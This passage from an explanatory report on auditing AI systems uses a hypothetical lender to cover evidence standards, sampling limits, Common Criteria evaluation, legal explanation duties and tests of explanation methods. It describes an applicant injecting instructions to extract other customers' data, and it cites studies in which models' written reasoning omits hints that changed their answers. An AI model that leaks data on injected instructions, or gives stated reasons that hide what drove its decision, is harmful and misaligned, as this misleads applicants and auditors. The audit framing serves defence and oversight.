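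The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) ranks the three methods more explicitly than NIST does. Interviews show what staff believe to be true, documents give evidence that the organisation is implementing its policies, and tests show what it has or has not done. The department expects most objectives to require testing.

Documents must be final to support a finding that a contractor meets a requirement. Working papers, drafts and unapproved policies do not qualify, because they are not yet official and may still change. The binding regulation, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, contains the same rule. If the lender were under such a scheme, an unsigned plan for testing its letters would not count, however well written.

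An AI auditor should apply this rule only to evidence in the auditee's favour, because a company could otherwise keep bad results out of an audit by never finalising them. Suppose the lender's engineers drafted a report on a test in which many decisions changed, and no manager approved it. The draft does not establish that the lender has a testing procedure, but it may be important evidence against the claim that the model is stable.

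Under CMMC, each requirement has several objectives, as in NIST's procedure, and a contractor that misses one fails the whole requirement. The maximum score at Level 2 is 110, and a contractor loses one, three or five points for each failed requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A contractor with enough serious gaps gets a negative score. Only two requirements allow partial credit. For example, a contractor that uses multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five.

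Assessors must sometimes give a finding of "met" when not everything works. They must do so for a temporary deficiency if the contractor has a proper plan to fix it and is making progress, and for a lasting exception, such as old test equipment that cannot meet the requirement, if the contractor's security plan describes it. A contractor that scores at least 80% can also receive a conditional status if its remaining gaps are of a permitted kind, and then has 180 days to fix them. People who rely on the result need to know about these allowances, so an AI scheme that copied them would have to publish them.

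When NIST (2021) announced the draft of its current manual, it warned that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". CMMC still uses NIST's procedures to produce pass-or-fail findings, which is understandable because contracting officers have to decide who is eligible. The Department of Defense leaves assessors to judge when they have seen "sufficient and adequate evidence" for each finding, where "adequate" corresponds to what accountants call "appropriate".

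### Evidence on a date and evidence over a period

An organisation that meets ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, can receive the same kind of certificate as the AI management certificate described earlier. In the first stage of the audit, the auditor reads the organisation's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. In the second stage, the auditor uses interviews, observation and a selection of records to check whether people follow the documented system. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation must justify any controls it leaves out.

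A failure doesn't necessarily prevent ISO/IEC 27001 certification. The organisation must first correct any failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether its management system can do its job, but the certification body can accept a plan to correct a minor one. A missing approval might therefore count as a minor failure in an ISO/IEC 27001 audit but fail a requirement outright in CMMC.

Accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report, which cover security and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

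Type 1 and Type 2 reports require different evidence. One of the lender's rules is that the head of risk must sign a test report before each release of the scoring model. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant could read the procedure, look at the release software and follow one release through it. This could be enough even if the lender had introduced the rule on 28 June. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant would need a complete list of releases from that period and would check that some or all of them had a signature dated before the release. If there were only four releases, it would be reasonable to check them all.

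An AI auditor usually needs evidence that covers a period, because the system can change during it. The lender's current cut-off took effect on 1 March, and the supplier may have replaced the language model at some other time. A sample of refusals from April would not be evidence about refusals in January. The auditor should therefore divide the period at each known change and take records from every part.

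### Seventeen assessors and the same scenario

Assessors who are free to decide how much evidence is enough may decide very differently. In *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments*, Therrien and Hastings (2026) investigated this by emailing an anonymous survey to 556 certified assessors and lead assessors from the scheme's official directory. They received 17 usable replies. The respondents were experienced, and ten had carried out more than ten CMMC assessments.

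The assessors surveyed all received the same scenario, in which an organisation with 200 users at four locations says it meets every access control requirement. They were asked what percentage of user accounts or systems they would usually sample. Their answers ranged from 1–3% to 95–100%, so of the 200 accounts, one assessor might check two and another nearly all. Several suggested 10–20%, and several declined to give a percentage. Many would adjust the sample to the quality of the evidence, or make sure it covered different locations, systems and levels of privilege.

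Respondents also disagreed about how large a sample is sufficient for high-risk controls, such as incident response or logging. Two chose below 10%, five chose 10–25%, two chose 26–50%, and eight said it depends. For documents such as training records, some accepted a single example and others wanted to see all of them.

Twelve of the 17 worked with assessment firms that did not provide a sampling method. Only two used a quantitative or statistical model to decide how much to sample. Most cited the organisation's size and complexity, their own experience, and the risk.

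The survey has serious limits. Only 3% of those invited gave a usable reply, and assessors who were already unhappy about sampling may have been more willing to answer. The replies are self-reported, and one researcher coded the open answers with no second person checking. Even if the 17 had been a random sample of all assessors, the 71% would be compatible with a true figure from about 44% to 90%. The wording may also have caused some of the spread, since one person could take "user accounts or systems" to mean accounts and another could take it to mean servers.

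Even with only a few assessors, the survey is good evidence that experienced people can read the same scenario and propose very different samples. It does not reliably show how common this is, or establish that the differences led to wrong certificates. Although 12 of the 17 respondents had seen inconsistent sampling occasionally or very frequently, 11 did not blame unclear or inconsistent sampling for problems in assessments. Therrien and Hastings report that most respondents wanted some common guidance but generally opposed fixed percentages.

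### What a clean sample proves

They were right to oppose fixed percentages, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the lender's 4,000 refusal letters give a wrong reason. Auditors call each such letter an exception. The auditor checks a random sample of the letters against the second program's list and finds no exceptions.

If a share p of the letters is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen letter is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n. If one letter in ten is wrong and the auditor reads 25, the chance of finding no wrong letters is 0.9^25, or about 7%. A clean sample of 25 is therefore quite possible even with 400 wrong letters in the files.

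To set an upper limit, the auditor finds the exception rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the exception rate. For three sample sizes it gives:

| Letters read, all correct | 95% upper limit on wrong letters | The same limit as a number out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 450 |
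| 60 | 4.9% | about 195 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 40 |

Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answers and is easy to do in one's head.

The first row means that if more than 11.3% of the letters were wrong, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 25 would contain no wrong letters. The true rate could still be zero. Whether that limit is low enough depends on the lender's claim. If the lender claims that at least 99% of its letters give the right reason, 60 correct letters are too few to support the claim at this level of confidence, and 299 are just enough. To support a claim of 99.9%, the auditor would have to read 2,995.

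The formula does not include population size. It assumes a very large population and slightly overstates the limit for a smaller one, but a sample of 299 letters gives almost the same limit for 4,000 refusals as for four million. A rule to sample 10% therefore gives very uneven results. A clean sample of 20 from 200 accounts leaves an upper limit of nearly 14%, while a clean sample of 2,000 from 20,000 accounts lowers it to 0.15%.

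By the same formula, the assessor who would check two of the 200 accounts could rule out only exception rates above 78% at 95% confidence. With six accounts, the figure is 39%. Checking so few may still be reasonable, because if one central setting controls every account's permissions, checking that setting and who can change it may provide more evidence than checking many accounts.

An AI auditor also has to ask, for each part of the system, whether checking a few cases gives good evidence about the rest. The lender's software compares every score with the same cut-off, so reading that code and trying a few values on either side gives good evidence about all the refusals. The language model writes each letter afresh and can make a mistake in one that it did not make in the last. Twenty correct letters are therefore much weaker evidence about the rest, so checking a random sample of letters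 is worth the effort.

If the auditor finds one wrong letter among 60, the upper limit rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%. The auditor may then read more letters and recalculate the limit for the larger sample, but may not replace the wrong letter with another and report a clean sample. The auditor should also find out why the letter was wrong, because a fault that affects every applicant with two jobs would matter more than an isolated slip.

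The calculation depends on conditions that no sample size can guarantee. The auditor must draw the letters at random from a complete list, and must recognise a wrong reason when reading one. The limit also applies only to the period and model versions from which the letters were sampled. The 95% therefore describes only the uncertainty from sampling, not the level of assurance for the audit as a whole.

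The sampled cases must also resemble the cases the auditor applies the result to. This is a reasonable assumption for last spring's letters, but not for attacks. Someone trying to make the language model reveal another customer's details will search for an input that works, so 299 harmless replies to ordinary applicants don't show that the attacker's chance of success is below 1%.

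## How product security evaluations grade assurance

An attacker needs only one input that works, so evaluators of security products ask how much effort a successful attack would take. Their main international standard is the Common Criteria. An accredited laboratory examines the product, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's account of how such evaluations fail.

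The standard grades assurance on seven levels, each specifying what evidence the developer must provide and what work the evaluator must do. Typical products are firewalls, smart cards and operating systems, whose developers can write down in advance what the product should do. Developers of learned models often can't do this, which limits how far the scale applies to AI.

### What the evaluator examines

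Under the Common Criteria (2022), an evaluator examines a target of evaluation, which can be a whole product, part of one, or several together. The developer describes it in a security target, a document that names the assets to protect, the threats to them and the requirements the developer claims the product meets. Functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as allowing only the head of risk to change the lender's cut-off. Assurance requirements specify what evidence the developer must provide and what the evaluator must do with it.

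Suppose the lender submits its loan system for evaluation. The assets would include customers' personal data. One threat would be an applicant who tries to extract another customer's details by typing instructions into the free-text box. The evaluator would ask whether the listed controls would counter this threat if they worked, which the standard calls sufficiency, and then whether they do work, which it calls correctness. Sufficiency here refers to the controls, not to the amount of evidence about them.

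The evaluator does not test anything outside the target's boundary. If the security target includes the assumption that administrators are not malicious, the evaluator treats this as true, although the evaluation can expose unrealistic assumptions. If the developer cannot get evidence about a third-party component, that component also goes outside the boundary, and the security target then states that it must work as intended. The lender could treat its rented language model this way, but the evaluation would then leave out the component that the applicant is attacking.

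Much of the work inside the boundary is practical. The evaluator sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions, runs the prescribed tests and looks for weaknesses. Patel gives the example of a security target that lists twelve ways of encrypting a connection when the device supports only nine. An evaluator discovers this by connecting to the device and offering it each method in turn.

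### The seven levels

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a fixed package of assurance requirements. The table summarises what each package in the Common Criteria (2022) adds to the one below it and which attacker the product must withstand.

| Level | Main evidence added | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | User guidance and a basic description of the interfaces; independent tests; a search of public sources for known weaknesses | Basic |
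| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design documents, the developer's test results and a vulnerability analysis by the evaluator | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | More complete test coverage and controls over the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete interface specification, a modular design, and source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
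| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and well-structured internals | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A formal high-level design, and independent confirmation of all the developer's test results | High |

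At EAL1, the evaluator can work without the developer's help. From EAL2 up, the developer has to cooperate, and the evaluator repeats some of the developer's tests. At EAL4, the developer provides the source code for all the security functions, and the evaluator analyses part of it. EAL4 is the highest level that a developer can probably afford for an existing product line.

The upper levels rely on stricter descriptions. A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed rules instead of free prose, and a formal one uses mathematics, so that someone can prove that a design matches its specification. EAL7 is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions, but developers have reached it. For example, the sec-certs database lists a French EAL7 certificate for a Thales product, valid from 16 February 2026.

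Some steps up the scale require more evidence without assuming a stronger attacker. A product at EAL3 has to withstand the same attacker as one at EAL2, but the evaluator has more evidence that it does. Developers may add a requirement from a higher level, such as the most demanding vulnerability analysis, to an EAL4 evaluation. They cannot claim a level if they leave out any of its requirements.

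ISO/IEC published a newer edition of the standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. In a draft of the part that defines the levels, ISO/IEC listed the main changes as a new structure and an updated package for composite products, so the levels have probably changed little.

### How evaluators score an attack

The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator's manual for Common Criteria, contains a points system for deciding which attackers a product can resist. The evaluator estimates what an attacker would need to find and exploit a weakness, then adds up the points for five factors to get the attack potential.

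| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
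| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A higher total means a harder attack. At EAL1 to EAL3, a product fails if any successful attack scores below 10. The threshold rises to 14 at EAL4, 20 at EAL5 and 25 at EAL6 and EAL7.

One example in the manual is a terminal that protects each account with a pass number of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and runs such as 7-6-5-4-3. In the worst case, a user chooses only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers without repeated digits, or 5,026 after excluding the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. At 60 guesses an hour, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

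This attack takes a few days and requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. The manual gives it a total of 1 point, so the product would fail at every level despite its lock.

An evaluator could score the attack on the lender's letters in the same way. If a proficient person finds instructions that work within a week, using public information and an ordinary computer, the attack scores 3 for expertise, 1 for time and perhaps 1 for access. With a total of 5, the system would fail at every level. If the easiest successful attack took an expert two months, it would score 14, and the system could still pass at EAL4. A certified product may therefore have a known weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit.

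According to the manual, its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. For AI, an evaluator should be careful with the points for inside knowledge, which can be as many as 11. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a paper on attacks on neural networks, repeats the advice to assume, as in cryptography, that as little as possible about an AI system is secret. Access may also be easier than it looks, because an attacker can rent the same language model and practise on it without the lender noticing. If somebody publishes working instructions, later attackers need hardly any time or skill.

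### Verdicts and samples

Evaluators using the Common Criteria manual give a verdict on each requirement. Every verdict is inconclusive until the evaluator can assign a pass or a fail. For a pass, the evaluator must complete the required work, find that the product meets the requirement, understand the evidence fully and see no obvious contradictions in it. Incoherent or contradictory evidence leads to a fail, even if the product is sound. The product passes overall only if every verdict is a pass.

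An inconclusive verdict separates missing information from a fault, unlike NIST's "other than satisfied". If the supplier never answers questions about the language model, the evaluator can leave the verdict inconclusive, but the lender still cannot get an overall pass. As in CMMC, evaluators may read draft documents but may not base verdicts on them.

The manual also defines the verb "check" as making a simple comparison that needs no expertise, and "examine" as analysing something with expertise. Buscemi and colleagues use "examine" in their activity for simulated attacks, but by these definitions the activity is a check.

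Evaluators may sample evidence that is fairly uniform, such as records from a well-defined process. They must justify the sample's size and make-up. They need larger samples to judge whether a product works correctly than to judge whether staff follow a procedure. The developer should not know exactly which items the evaluators will choose.

The manual calls for samples that represent all the relevant components, interfaces and sites, and advises against random ones. This helps to find a fault that affects only one kind of hardware, for example. But the earlier calculation of an upper limit on the share of wrong letters would not be valid for such a sample.

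Its rule on errors also suits documents better than language models. After a systematic error, the developer corrects the problem and the evaluator takes a completely new sample. A sporadic error may not require a new sample if someone can explain it properly. This exception is reasonable for a slip in a test record, but a language model that writes one wrong letter in 60 will probably write more, even if nobody can find a pattern.

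### What a learned model can supply

Some evidence is about as easy to provide for a learned model as for ordinary software. For example, EAL1 requires a unique label for the version under evaluation. The lender can compute a digital fingerprint of the file containing the scoring model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and the evaluator can check it against the file in service. The cut-off and the software that prepares the entries also need labels, because changing either can alter decisions. For the rented language model, the lender may have only the supplier's version name.

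From EAL2, the developer must use a system to control versions and changes, and by EAL5 this system must cover the development tools. A model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, so the lender should keep the data, training program and settings under the same control. An evaluator could then establish which data was used to train version 4.2.

Security evaluators' testing methods can also be applied to a learned model. The evaluator could rerun all 10,000 applications from the income test, because the test is automated. It is harder to show that the tests cover enough of the model's behavior. Ordinary code often treats a whole range of values alike, so a few tests around the edges of the range give good evidence about the rest, but a learned model may not behave so regularly. The lender can show that its tests included every type of entry, but not that they covered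 every way the model might combine those entries.

Penetration tests also transfer well, because the evaluator can attack a system without understanding its internals. A failed attack is harder to interpret. Patel describes a device that rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recording shows that the connection closed, but not why. Similarly, if the language model does not follow an applicant's instructions, the evaluator cannot tell from the letter whether a safeguard worked or the model happened to write something else. The evaluator may also have carried out the attack badly, which *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* describes as a frequent problem. So the evaluator should repeat the attack, vary its wording and confirm that it works on a system without the safeguard.

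### What it cannot readily supply

A functional specification describes the interfaces to a product's security functions precisely enough for the evaluator to compare them with the claims. At EAL4 it must be complete. For the program that controls the cut-off, the lender can first write the rule that only the head of risk may change the cut-off. The evaluator can then find that rule in the code and test it.

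The lender can also specify which entries the scoring model accepts and that it returns a probability. It cannot specify the right probability for each applicant, because it trained the model to find a relationship that nobody knew how to write down. But it can set limits on the model's behaviour, such as requiring 99% of decisions to stay the same after a small change in income. Letters are harder to specify, because many different letters could acceptably present the same list of reasons. The lender can require each letter to give the listed reasons and leave out other people's details, but it cannot work out in advance how the model will respond to everything an applicant might type.

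The design documents have a similar gap. In ordinary software, each module has a stated function, and an evaluator can follow a security decision from one module to the next. An engineer can describe a neural network's layers just as exactly, but the description does not show which parameters make the model refuse an instruction. At EAL4, the lender could hand over the parameters as its equivalent of source code, but the evaluator could not read them like code. The lender might then supply every document on the list without giving the evaluator the understanding those documents normally provide. EAL6 also calls for "minimally complex internals", which seems unachievable for a large language model.

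Some learned models are less opaque than this. If the scoring model only adds up points for ten entries, its formula fully describes what it computes, and an evaluator can work out any score by hand. The formula still does not show whether the score is a good estimate of the applicant's risk.

### Proposals for evaluating AI products

Standards bodies and laboratories are trying to adapt the Common Criteria to AI. In ISO/IEC project 26160, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a working group has drafted AI-specific notes for the assurance requirements and for the evaluator's work. The draft also discusses adding a new class of functional requirements for AI.

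The programme of the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference in Rome (ICCC, 2026) included a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI and a talk on systems with language models. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), another talk, presented a protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. A protection profile states the security needs of a type of product, so that different vendors can make the same claims. The presenters proposed using conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration tests on AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, rather than concentrating on attacks against the model itself. Existing laboratories could probably do much of this work, but it might miss attacks such as an applicant misleading a language model with a carefully worded sentence.

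These are proposals rather than certificates for AI products. Some certified products may already contain learned components, since the standard's examples include biometric devices. A buyer would have to read the security target to find out whether the evaluation covered those components.

### High levels and narrow claims

The lender could avoid most of the difficulties with learned models by having only a small part of its system evaluated. Suppose an ordinary program gives the language model only the current applicant's data. This is a sensible protection, because the model cannot reveal customer records it never received. The lender could specify this program completely and perhaps have it evaluated at EAL5 or EAL6. But the certificate would cover only access to customer records, not whether the scoring model is accurate or the letters give the right reasons.

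*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) explains that a product must meet all the assurance requirements for its level, but the level does not prescribe its security features. The level reflects how thoroughly the evaluator examined the stated claims, whatever those claims are. A refused applicant might therefore learn more from an EAL2 evaluation that covered the letters than from an EAL6 evaluation that left them out. The standard forbids presenting the evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product, but Patel reports that buyers rarely check whether the evaluation's boundary excludes the parts they rely on.

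Even products certified at a high level can have serious faults inside the boundary. Researchers have found critical weaknesses in some of them, including ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva. Patel does not estimate how common such failures are, and writes from experience at a single laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

The US scheme has dropped the levels and now requires each product to match a protection profile, with no requirements left out or added. Competing firewalls must therefore meet the same profile. A profile for lending software could require the letters to be inside the boundary, so that no lender could get a certificate by leaving them out.

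## Evidence that a system's decisions can be explained

Even an evaluation that covered the lender's letters would need to define a good letter. Suppose a letter says that the lender refused a loan because of high debt and a missed payment. An auditor can separately test whether these two entries pushed the score over the cut-off (fidelity), whether the applicant can understand the letter and use it to spot a mistake or decide what to change, and whether the lender has met its legal duty to explain.

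Auditors need separate evidence that an explanation is accurate, that the applicant can understand it, and that it meets legal requirements. A list of variable names and values may match the model exactly but mean nothing to the applicant. A letter that blames a rejection on low income may be easy to follow even if income wasn't the reason. An accurate, clear letter can still break the law if it doesn't mention the applicant's right to have a person review the case.

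### What the lender must explain by law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The lender's software declines every application above the cut-off without human involvement, so these refusals fall under the GDPR.

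The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this right means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient in an automated assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and another Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

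The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that sending the algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty. The words "actually applied" also make fidelity part of the legal duty, because a letter that gives the wrong reasons, however clear, describes a procedure the lender did not apply.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An auditor who finds "commercially confidential" in a reply to an applicant should ask whether the lender was willing to show the withheld material to the authority.

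Regulators have fined companies for explaining automated decisions poorly. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and good credit history. When he asked why, it gave him only general information about its scoring, according to the law firm MTR Legal. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 after similar rejections and inadequate replies, and reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). Because customers in both cases had asked why they in particular were rejected, an auditor should read the replies the lender actually sent, not just its template.

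Consumer credit law adds a more specific duty. Under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* of the European Parliament and the Council (2023), a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data can request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. A lender that refuses an application must promptly tell the consumer that the assessment was automated, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. National laws had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). In October, Spain still had to adapt its law, and Brussels gave it two months to do so, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). The auditor has to assess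 the lender against national law, because that is the law that binds it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. Someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The GDPR and consumer credit law already cover most of it for the lender's automatic refusals.

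The law is less clear for applications in the narrow band below the cut-off, because a reviewer decides them. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU read the GDPR broadly and treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Consumer credit law requires only that the assessment involve automated processing, so it probably covers the reviewers' refusals too and leaves little for Article 86 to cover.

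It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The lender gains little by waiting, since it already owes explanations under the other two laws.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard should carry over to Article 86, because both rights exist so that people can act on the information. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also calls for companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request. The argument about purpose is persuasive, but the court was interpreting the GDPR. The European Commission and the EU's data protection board have been preparing joint guidelines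 on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. In June 2026 the privacy association IAPP reported that a final version could come by the end of the year.

### Matching the test to the method

None of these laws prescribes a technique, a point Verma and colleagues make about the AI Act and auditing in particular. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, describes methods of explanation and the purposes they suit, but it is guidance and sets no threshold for the lender to meet. The auditor has to choose tests that fit the method the lender uses.

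The easiest case is an inherently interpretable model, one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as the ten-entry scorecard mentioned earlier. The auditor can write a separate program from the published points table, run every application through it and compare the scores. If they all match, the table describes the model exactly. The auditor should still check the entries, because one called "behavioural index 7" would leave the scorecard barely interpretable.

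For a more complicated model, the lender might use feature attribution, which divides the score among the model's inputs. Many tools do this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the cut-off is a 15% probability of default. With ordinary values for debt and payment history, the model puts an applicant's probability at 6%. High debt alone raises it to 8%, a missed payment alone to 9%, and the two together to 20%.

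How much of the 14-point increase is due to the debt depends on the order in which we add the entries. If debt comes first, it adds 2 points and the missed payment adds 12. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 3 and the debt adds 11. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders:

Debt: (2 + 11) / 2 = 6.5 points

Missed payment: (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5 points

The two numbers add up to 14, as they should. Ten entries can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software uses shortcuts, some exact and some approximate.

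The result also depends on what counts as an ordinary value. An applicant's income may be typical of all applicants but low compared with the incomes of those the lender accepts. Income then counts as a reason for the refusal only if the applicant is compared with the accepted group. Both calculations are correct, so the lender must document which comparison it uses and must not imply in its letters that it used the other.

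Deletion tests whether the listed entries matter. The auditor replaces them with ordinary values, runs the model again and records how far its estimate falls, then repeats the test with the same number of unlisted entries. If replacing the three listed entries lowers the average estimate for refused applicants from 22% to 9%, and replacing three others lowers it only to 19%, the listed entries affect the estimate more. The replacement values should come from real, similar applicants, because a model may behave oddly on combinations that were not in its training data. Overlapping entries can also mislead the auditor. For example, replacing total debt may change the estimate little if the model still receives the monthly repayments.

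**Parameter randomisation** tests whether explanations depend on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied it to methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification. When they replaced the models' learned parameters with random ones, some methods still highlighted much the same areas, so those methods could not have been explaining the trained model. They also retrained models on shuffled labels, which is more practical for a scoring model built from decision trees. The auditor shuffles the record of who repaid, retrains the model and checks that the explanations change. Passing this test rules out a method that ignores what the model learned, but does not show that any particular explanation is right.

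Running an explanation method several times can reveal explanations that depend on chance, although a stable explanation can still be wrong. LIME, a popular method, makes random changes to a loan application and fits a simple model to the results. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction on different runs. A lender can hide this by always using the same random seed, so the auditor should try several. If the main reason for a refusal switches between debt and rent, the lender has no sound basis for naming either.

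**Counterfactuals** are statements such as "we would have approved your application if your debt had been €2,000 lower". They closely match the CJEU's remark about changes in the data, and they are easy to test. The auditor makes the stated change and runs the application again, which a script can do for all 4,000 refusals from the first half of the year. Entries that depend on the debt, such as monthly repayments, have to be changed too.

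The script must run the complete decision software, not only the scoring model. For example, if the lower debt reduces the estimate to 14% but human review starts at 13%, the applicant would have been sent to review, so the promise of approval is false.

A counterfactual can be true without giving the main reason for a decision. In the earlier example, either a normal debt level or a clean payment record would have brought the estimate below the cut-off. A much higher income might have done so too, even though the applicant's income was ordinary. The lender can tell the applicant that a higher income would have helped, but not that low income caused the refusal.

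Companies can make a system's explanations look harmless while its decisions depend on other factors, so an auditor should never accept plausible explanations without testing them.

### Why 95% agreement can be a poor result

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. Suppose the lender's second program takes its reasons from a surrogate of the scoring model, a small decision tree. The lender received 40,000 applications in the first half of the year and declined 10% of them. It reports that the tree agrees with the scoring model in 95% of cases.

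| Scoring model's decision | Applications | Tree agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 4,000 | 2,800 | 70% |
| Not declined | 36,000 | 35,200 | 97.8% |
| All | 40,000 | 38,000 | 95% |

The lender must give reasons to the 4,000 people it declined. The tree would not have declined 1,200 of them, so it cannot supply the reasons for their letters. For the other 2,800, the tree's grounds for refusal may differ from those behind the lender's actual decision. The tree can therefore provide correct reasons for at most 70% of the people declined.

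The 95% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because a surrogate that never declined anyone would agree with the scoring model 90% of the time.

The auditor should therefore ask how often the tree agrees with the system on refused applications. A random sample of 100 applications would include only about ten refusals, and if the tree agreed on seven of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence. It is more efficient to sample the refusals directly, and then test the reasons by deleting the inputs they cite and checking how the output changes.

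### When a language model gives the reasons

The lender's language model only turns a list into a letter and makes no decisions, so the auditor can compare the letter with the list without knowing what went on inside the model. The audit would be harder if the lender let a language model decide complaints. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the lender might file that text as the reason for the decision.

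In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of honesty.

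Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

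The 25% and 0.04% figures are for the same model, but they don't conflict because they count different cases. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which an outside influence had already changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all the pairs, and in most of them nothing encouraged the model to contradict itself. Chen and colleagues' design is more useful to an auditor, who wants to know whether an improper influence would appear in the model's stated reasons if there was one.

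Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind defend written reasoning for a different purpose, catching complicated misbehaviour. When they made a task so hard that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning revealed what the model was doing. But a model can favour one applicant over another without long written calculations, and they accept that in a bias audit the reasoning can be a rationalisation.

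All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have quite different rates. An auditor can run a small version of the hint test on the model in use. They could take 100 past complaints and add a note to each saying that a colleague considers the refusal correct. Suppose the decision changes in 20 cases and the stated reasons mention the note in 6 of them. The rate is 30%, but with only 20 relevant cases the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%. That would still be enough to reject a claim that the stated reasons always reflect what drove the decision. The auditor should also run the unchanged complaints several times to find out how often the decision changes without any note.

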